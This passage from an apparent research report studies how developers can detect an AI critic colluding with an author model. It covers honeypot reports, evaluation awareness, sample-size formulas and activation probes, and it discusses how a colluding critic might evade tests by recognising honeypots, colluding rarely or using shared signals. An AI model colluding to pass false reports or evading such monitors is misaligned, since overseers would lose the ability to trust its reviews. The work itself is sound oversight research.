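The honeypot has to be indistinguishable from the author's real work because a colluding critic that recognises it will reject it. The developer would then have evidence of honesty from a critic that still passes the author's own false reports. Details other than the false claim could also give the honeypot away. The report might describe a toy network that nobody would deploy, have a shorter log than usual, or arrive in a batch of ten reports about lying when the critic normally sees one a month. Compiled circuits are useful for planted errors but poor material for honeypots, because a critic may recognise the benchmark and has no reason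 to care what people believe about a network that counts letters.

Before using the honeypots, the developer can check whether they can be told apart from real reports. She mixes 100 of them with 100 of the author's real reports on similar subjects and asks a trusted model to sort the two kinds. Guessing would get about 50% right and rarely fall outside 43% to 57%. If the trusted model gets 70% right, it has found a difference, which the developer should remove. Even if it gets only 50% right, a more capable critic might still find a difference that it missed.

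Honeypots can also miss a critic that relies on a shared signal to know which false claims to pass. The author wrote the original report honestly, so the edited version will probably lack the signal, and the critic will reject the false claim as an honest mistake. The developer can reduce this problem by sending every report, real or honeypot, through the paraphraser or the fixed claim form, which also gives them all the same style. A critic that can still collude after that will mostly be one that decides from the claim itself, which honeypots can catch.

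A critic that approves a honeypot report may have made an honest mistake, so the developer needs to pair each honeypot with a harmless report that has the same flaw, as in the experiment proposed earlier. She also needs a script that withdraws every honeypot after the critic's verdict, so that nobody acts on a false claim she invented.

Honeypots may deter collusion as well as detect it. Suppose a critic sees ten real reports a year on a subject that it might protect. Adding ten honeypots that it can't tell from real ones raises the chance of discovery each time it colludes, which is d in the inequality for Tirole's supervisor, to at least 0.5. But this deters only a critic that knows about the honeypots and has something to lose if it is caught.

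### Whether the critic knows it is being tested

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, using their autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This measure flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. It flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

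So a developer can't rely on the critic to write that a report looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more promising result for honeypots when they had Claude rewrite the user's part of the prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One original prompt was an exam question that gave spectroscopy data and asked for the name of a compound. In the new version, a chemist has just made something in the lab and wants help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations.

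Several of the differences were small enough to be chance, and on some evaluations awareness was already too low to fall much. The measure is also better for comparing prompts than for estimating what the model believes. On a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, measured awareness was lower than the awareness the model openly expressed. The result therefore supports making honeypots realistic, but a developer can't use it to determine how realistic they need to be. Lower awareness also matters only if it changes the verdict, and these comparisons did not measure whether it does.

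Evaluation awareness is probably less of a problem for planted errors than for honeypot reports. In the 1998 *BMJ* trial, one group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and performance didn't differ significantly between groups. A reviewer that knows it is being tested may try harder, but it can't gain an ability it lacks. A critic can hide its loyalty to the writer more easily than a lack of ability, because if it recognises a honeypot, it only has to tell the truth about it.

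### How many reports a test needs

Suppose the developer wants to know whether her critic misses more of the author's errors than of a stranger's. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and p̄ is their average, the number of reports she needs in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This version of the earlier formula keeps the 5% significance level but raises the chance of detecting the difference from 80% to 90%. In the earlier example of 100 claims, an honest critic missed 30% of errors and one with shared blind spots missed 60%. Telling these apart takes about 56 reports in each group. Telling 40% from 30% takes about 476 in each.

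By this standard, most published tests are too small to distinguish between similar reviewers. The two best configurations in Litvak's test caught 71 and 66 errors. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 1,800 errors per configuration, or fewer if both reviewed the same papers and the developer compared their results error by error. Litvak therefore advises readers not to draw conclusions from the order of systems with close scores.

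Running the critic on 952 reports would cost less than $300 at the price Litvak paid for GPT-5.5, about 30 cents a paper. Having people confirm that several hundred planted errors are real would cost more. Invalid errors could easily spoil the comparison, since a 10% share of them in one group is enough to raise its miss rate from 30% to 37%.

The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. Ten errors in one report give the developer less evidence than one error in each of ten reports, because whatever confuses the critic about one part of an experiment may affect its judgement of the other parts.

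If a critic passes none of n honeypot reports, a developer can be 95% confident that its true pass rate on such reports is below about 3/n. A critic with pass rate p would pass none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper bound on the pass rate is therefore about 5% with 60 honeypots and about 1% with 300.

This bound is useful only if the flaw is so plain that an honest critic would always reject it. If the flaws are subtler, an honest critic that misses 30% of them would pass about 18 of the 60 honeypots, so the developer has to compare the honeypots with their harmless twins. Plain flaws can also fail to expose collusion, because a colluding critic may refuse to pass a claim that any later reader would see is wrong.

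### Why rare collusion escapes

Comparing the honeypots with their harmless twins becomes much harder if the critic colludes on only some of the honeypots, either because it recognises the others as tests or because it chooses to collude only sometimes. If it passes 30% of the harmless twins by mistake, it will pass all the honeypots on which it colludes and 30% of the rest.

| Share of honeypots on which the critic colludes | Honeypots it passes | Reports needed in each group |
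|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 65% | 41 |
| 10% | 37% | About 950 |
| 1% | 30.7% | About 91,000 |

If the critic colludes every time and never recognises a test, a handful of honeypots will expose it, although the formula is only approximate for such small numbers. If it recognises nine in ten honeypots, the developer needs about 950 of them and the same number of twins. She is unlikely to have 950 convincing reports about components that signal lying, so making honeypots more realistic is usually a better use of her time than making more of them.

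The choice of subjects is just as important. In the earlier example, a critic read 1,000 wrong claims and colluded to protect 10 of them, which raised its overall miss rate from 20% to 20.8%. If the planted errors covered the same mix of subjects, telling those rates apart would take about 53,000 reports from each of two critics. If 60 honeypots were written on subjects drawn at random from that mix, there would be a 55% chance that none of them involved anything the critic wanted to protect.

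As with the earlier tests, she should therefore concentrate on the few subjects where a model has a plausible motive, but this works only if she guesses the motive correctly. If a critic protects a subject she hasn't thought of, it can reject every honeypot about lying and still collude elsewhere. Even if it rejects all of 300 honeypots, she can put an upper limit on how often it colludes only for claims like the ones she tested.

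### Telling the explanations apart

If the critic misses many of the author's errors, the two models may share a blind spot or be colluding. The developer can partly separate these explanations by taking a mistake the author really made, such as generalising from one sentence template, and putting it into a report by an unrelated model. If the critic misses it there too, a blind spot is the likelier explanation, because a critic colluding only to protect the author would have caught it. The test is weaker if the critic colludes for a shared goal, since it might pass a falsehood that serves that goal in any model's report. In that case, the developer has to compare how the critic treats different subjects, using the honeypots and their twins.

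The last column of the table refers to the paired test of original and paraphrased reports. A critic may fit more than one row.

| Explanation | Errors in a stranger's report | Errors of the kind the author makes | The author's reports after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Misses many | Misses about as many | Little change |
| Shared blind spot | Catches most, unless they are errors the author would also make | Misses more, whoever wrote the report | Little change |
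| Self-attribution bias | Catches most | Misses more if the report appears as the critic's own earlier reply | Little change in the same place, but fewer misses if the user supplies the report in a new conversation |
| Collusion that uses a shared signal | Catches most | Passes those that the author has marked | Passes fewer |
| Collusion that needs no signal | Catches most | Passes those that serve the author or a shared end | Little change |

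## Whether collusion can be read from the critic's activations

A critic that recognises a honeypot can behave honestly until the test is over, so a developer wants evidence from its real reviews. The verdicts alone don't show whether the critic is colluding, but the developer can record its activations during those reviews and run a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, in this case whether the model is colluding.

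Most probes are logistic regressions. If h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, the probe calculates

score = w·h + b

and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training chooses the weights w and the constant b from examples whose labels are known. With activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.1, the score is 1.0 and the probability of collusion is 73%. The open model Qwen3-32B has 5,120 activations at each layer and position, but the calculation is the same.

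### Combining the scores of several agents

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to groups of four agents. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a committee discusses a decision and votes. In the colluding version, two members had a private channel and instructions to push for the worse option. The researchers kept the 36 runs in which both members clearly did so, and trained a probe to distinguish the colluding members from the honest ones.

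They then combined the four agents' data in five ways. Three methods use the agents' scores. Suppose these are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1. The first method takes the highest, 2.1. The second subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, giving 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. The third feeds four summary figures, such as the range and the variance, into another classifier. The other two methods use the full activations. One measures how similar the agents' activations are, and the other classifies all four sets together.

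The table gives the AUROC of the best method in each case. The probes were trained only on committees. The "new settings" are six other kinds of group work. In one of them, code review, the author of a flawed change colludes with one of three reviewers. In the last column, the colluders pass information in ordinary conversation.

| Model | Committees | New settings, average | Code review | Hidden signals |
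|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

These figures overstate the performance a developer could expect, because the developer would not know in advance which method would work best. For GPT-OSS-20B on hidden signals, the methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The code-review column is based on at most six colluding and six honest runs per model. A method with a high AUROC can also miss most colluding groups when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama in the new settings, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate on honest groups.

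An author and a critic are also harder to check than a committee, because there may be no honest agent to compare them with. If both collude and score 2.1 and 1.8, the gap between them is only 0.3. The highest score is still 2.1, but to use it the developer would have to rely on the level of the scores, which tends to shift from one task to another.

### Three reasons the scores are too high

Every colluder in Rose and colleagues' training data had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had. The researchers checked for accidental differences by training a probe to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. Because neither half had received the instruction, this check can't rule out that a probe trained to detect collusion may be detecting the instruction instead.

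Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested that explanation and found two other problems with the usual evaluations. They reused the committee scenarios and added a code-review task, in which a board decides whether to merge a change with a hidden flaw and colluders try to get it approved. The task has 36 scenarios and 1,476 episodes, including 504 attempts at collusion, of which 316 succeeded. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3-14B.

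One problem is that a committee's vote can reveal the collusion. If researchers score the committee after it votes and count only successful collusion, a rule that checks for votes for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using any model's activations. The rule can't work before the vote. Two language models that judged the transcripts fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt, successful or not, before anyone votes.

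Comparisons with monitors that read the conversation can also make probes look better than they are. In 52% of code-review attempts, no colluder argued for approval in public before the vote, so those monitors had little to detect. A critic that colludes by leaving out an objection would be similarly hard to catch from its text.

The most serious problem is that a detector may respond to the instruction to collude rather than to collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman added "decliners", agents that received the same instruction as the colluders and a note that they had decided not to follow it. A probe trained by the published method could not distinguish colluders from decliners in the committee setting (AUROC 0.46) or in code review. A different published detector, which detects activations unlike those of normal agents, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

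### Taking the instruction away

Including decliners and honest groups among the negative training examples seemed to solve this. The new probe separated colluders from decliners perfectly. But most of the separation disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and had the model process the same replies again.

| Measure | Committee | Code review |
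|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against decliners, instruction present | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, colluders against decliners, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Attempts caught by this probe at 1% false alarms | 86% | 87% |
| Attempts caught from the agents' public positions | 5% | 36% |
| Attempts caught by a probe trained on free choices | 45% | 49% |

Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the drop. Comparing only runs that kept the instruction avoids this problem. The probe flagged 90% of the runs in which colluders acted, and still flagged 59% of those in which they neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

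The last row of the table comes from a probe that could not rely on the instruction, because Mohsin and Rahman gave all the agents the same invitation to collude and told them the decision was theirs. They trained the probe to separate agents that joined from those that refused. Its AUROC on the committee task was still 0.73 after they removed the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the agent's own choice. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not improve the probe. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for an honest reason.

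Even a probe this weak could narrow a developer's search. Suppose a critic reviews 5,000 claims and colludes on 10. If the rates from code review held here, the probe would flag about 5 of the 10 and about 50 others, leaving the developer about 55 claims to check instead of 5,000. If the 10 were among 50 claims about how networks hide information, and she ran the probe only on those, she could expect it to flag about 5 of the 10 and fewer than one of the other 40.

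### Collusion that nobody asked for

The rates may not carry over to the worst case, in which the critic acquired its aim in training, without an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman came closest to testing this case by fine-tuning some agents on colluders' replies and then giving every agent the same honest prompt. The probe that had relied on the instruction separated the fine-tuned agents from controls with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the control groups. The free-choice probe flagged none of the controls but only 14% of the groups with fine-tuned agents. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected traces of the replies used in training rather than a goal.

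Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on a task that more closely resembles an author and a critic. Two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a fault in the setup prevents them from sending enough information to check it properly. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, though nobody had told the agents to collude. They acknowledge that the agents may have just judged badly. Three of their five methods scored about 0.50, and the best scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also scored 0.50 on published episodes from the study that introduced this task. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 on those episodes, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

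Nobody has yet shown that a probe reliably detects a critic's own decision to pass a claim it judges misleading. Probes work well when someone has given the model a collusive goal, so they could still be useful if an instruction reached the critic without the developer's knowledge.

### Instruction, secrecy and topic

Research on single models has run into the same difficulty. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probes detected whether a model had been given a deceptive prompt, not whether it went on to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of honest and deceptive instruction pair used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probes' performance. They recommend building probes for specific threats rather than for deception in general.

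The reports that most need a probe are about lying and how to detect it, and earlier work cited by Mohsin and Rahman found that deception probes also fire on honest text that discusses deception. If a critic's probe is trained on honeypots about lying and harmless reports about grammar, it could learn to recognise the subject instead of collusion. The harmless reports should therefore include accurate ones about lying.

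*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why more data of the same kind would not help. In a simple game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. On every ally trial, the true value and the answer the model should give are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. For one model trained to deceive rivals, such a probe detected truth on rival trials with an AUROC of 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

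An honest critic's reviews have the same defect. The critic passes the claims it judges sound and rejects those it judges misleading, so a probe trained on its reviews could learn to detect the verdict instead of the judgement. If the critic later colluded by passing a claim it judged misleading, the probe might then indicate that the critic had judged the claim sound.

A developer could avoid this by collecting reviews in which judgement, verdict and instruction vary independently. To find out the critic's judgement of a claim, she could ask it about the experiment in a new conversation, without the instruction.

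| Review | Told to pass the claim | Judges it misleading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claim | No | No | Pass |
| Wrong claim, honest miss | No | No | Pass |
| Wrong claim, honest catch | No | Yes | Reject |
| Sound claim, critic obeys | Yes | No | Pass |
| Wrong claim, critic obeys | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Wrong claim, critic refuses | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Unprompted collusion | No | Yes | Pass |

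She would train the probe on the first six rows to predict the third column. The two rows in which the critic obeys have the same instruction and verdict, so they differ only in the critic's judgement. She could then look for reviews in which the probe indicates "misleading" but the critic passed the claim. This would also distinguish collusion from a shared blind spot.

The design is untested, and it might fail on the last row, for which she has no examples. Detection is also harder than in Jayabahu's game, where the prompt includes the secret bit and the probe may be finding a copy of it. Here the critic has to infer that 20 template sentences are poor evidence about head 2.6.

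### The probe's reading is also a mechanism claim

When the probe flags a review, the developer is relying on the claim that a certain direction in the critic's activations shows collusion. This is a mechanism claim and needs review like any other. If an author model chose the training examples and found the direction, and a critic with the same weights approved the result, the developer would be trusting the models she built the probe to check. Adding more copies of the same model as reviewers wouldn't remove this circularity.

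A simple probe can test for collusion without relying on another model, if people and scripts do the work. The developer can read the training reviews and confirm their labels, and an ordinary program can fit the probe's weights. She can then count how often the probe is right on reviews it didn't train on, without having to accept that the direction it finds "represents collusion". She can also have a script erase that direction while the critic works and see whether its verdicts change. When Mohsin and Rahman did this to colluders on a committee, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, compared with 43% when they erased a random direction. Adding the direction to those that had declined to collude did not make them collude, so it may track having the goal rather than deciding to act on it.

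These checks remove the need to trust another model, but they don't establish what the probe measures outside the tested cases. Jayabahu trained two probes that were both 100% accurate on new ally trials under the same prompt. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Someone who checked only the ally trials would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

The probe is also limited by its labels. A person can confirm that a critic received an instruction and passed a wrong claim, but she can't confirm that it decided by itself to collude, because that is what she needs the probe to detect. She can still use the probe to choose which claims to rerun, since a rerun doesn't depend on the probe being right. Treating a low score as proof of honesty would be circular, because it assumes that the probe detects the collusion she can't confirm.

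More complex tools, such as autoencoders that describe activations in English, are harder to check this way because a language model writes the descriptions, which can be false even when the tool scores well.

### When the critic belongs to someone else

Running a probe requires access to the critic's weights and activations while it runs. Developers have this for their own models and for open-weight ones, but companies that sell access to a closed model normally return only text. A developer who chooses another company's critic to reduce shared errors may therefore have to give up the probe. Rose and colleagues point out that the company could run probes on its own model, though the developer would then have to trust the probe's training data and threshold, and the company's reports.

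*AgentDecept* (2026) tries to get around this by replaying transcripts from Google's closed Gemini model through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing the open model's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The activations come from a model reading the transcript, not the model that wrote it, so this method can detect only what the text reveals. If a critic noticed the missing test of head 2.6 and didn't mention it, the replay would probably not show that the critic had noticed.
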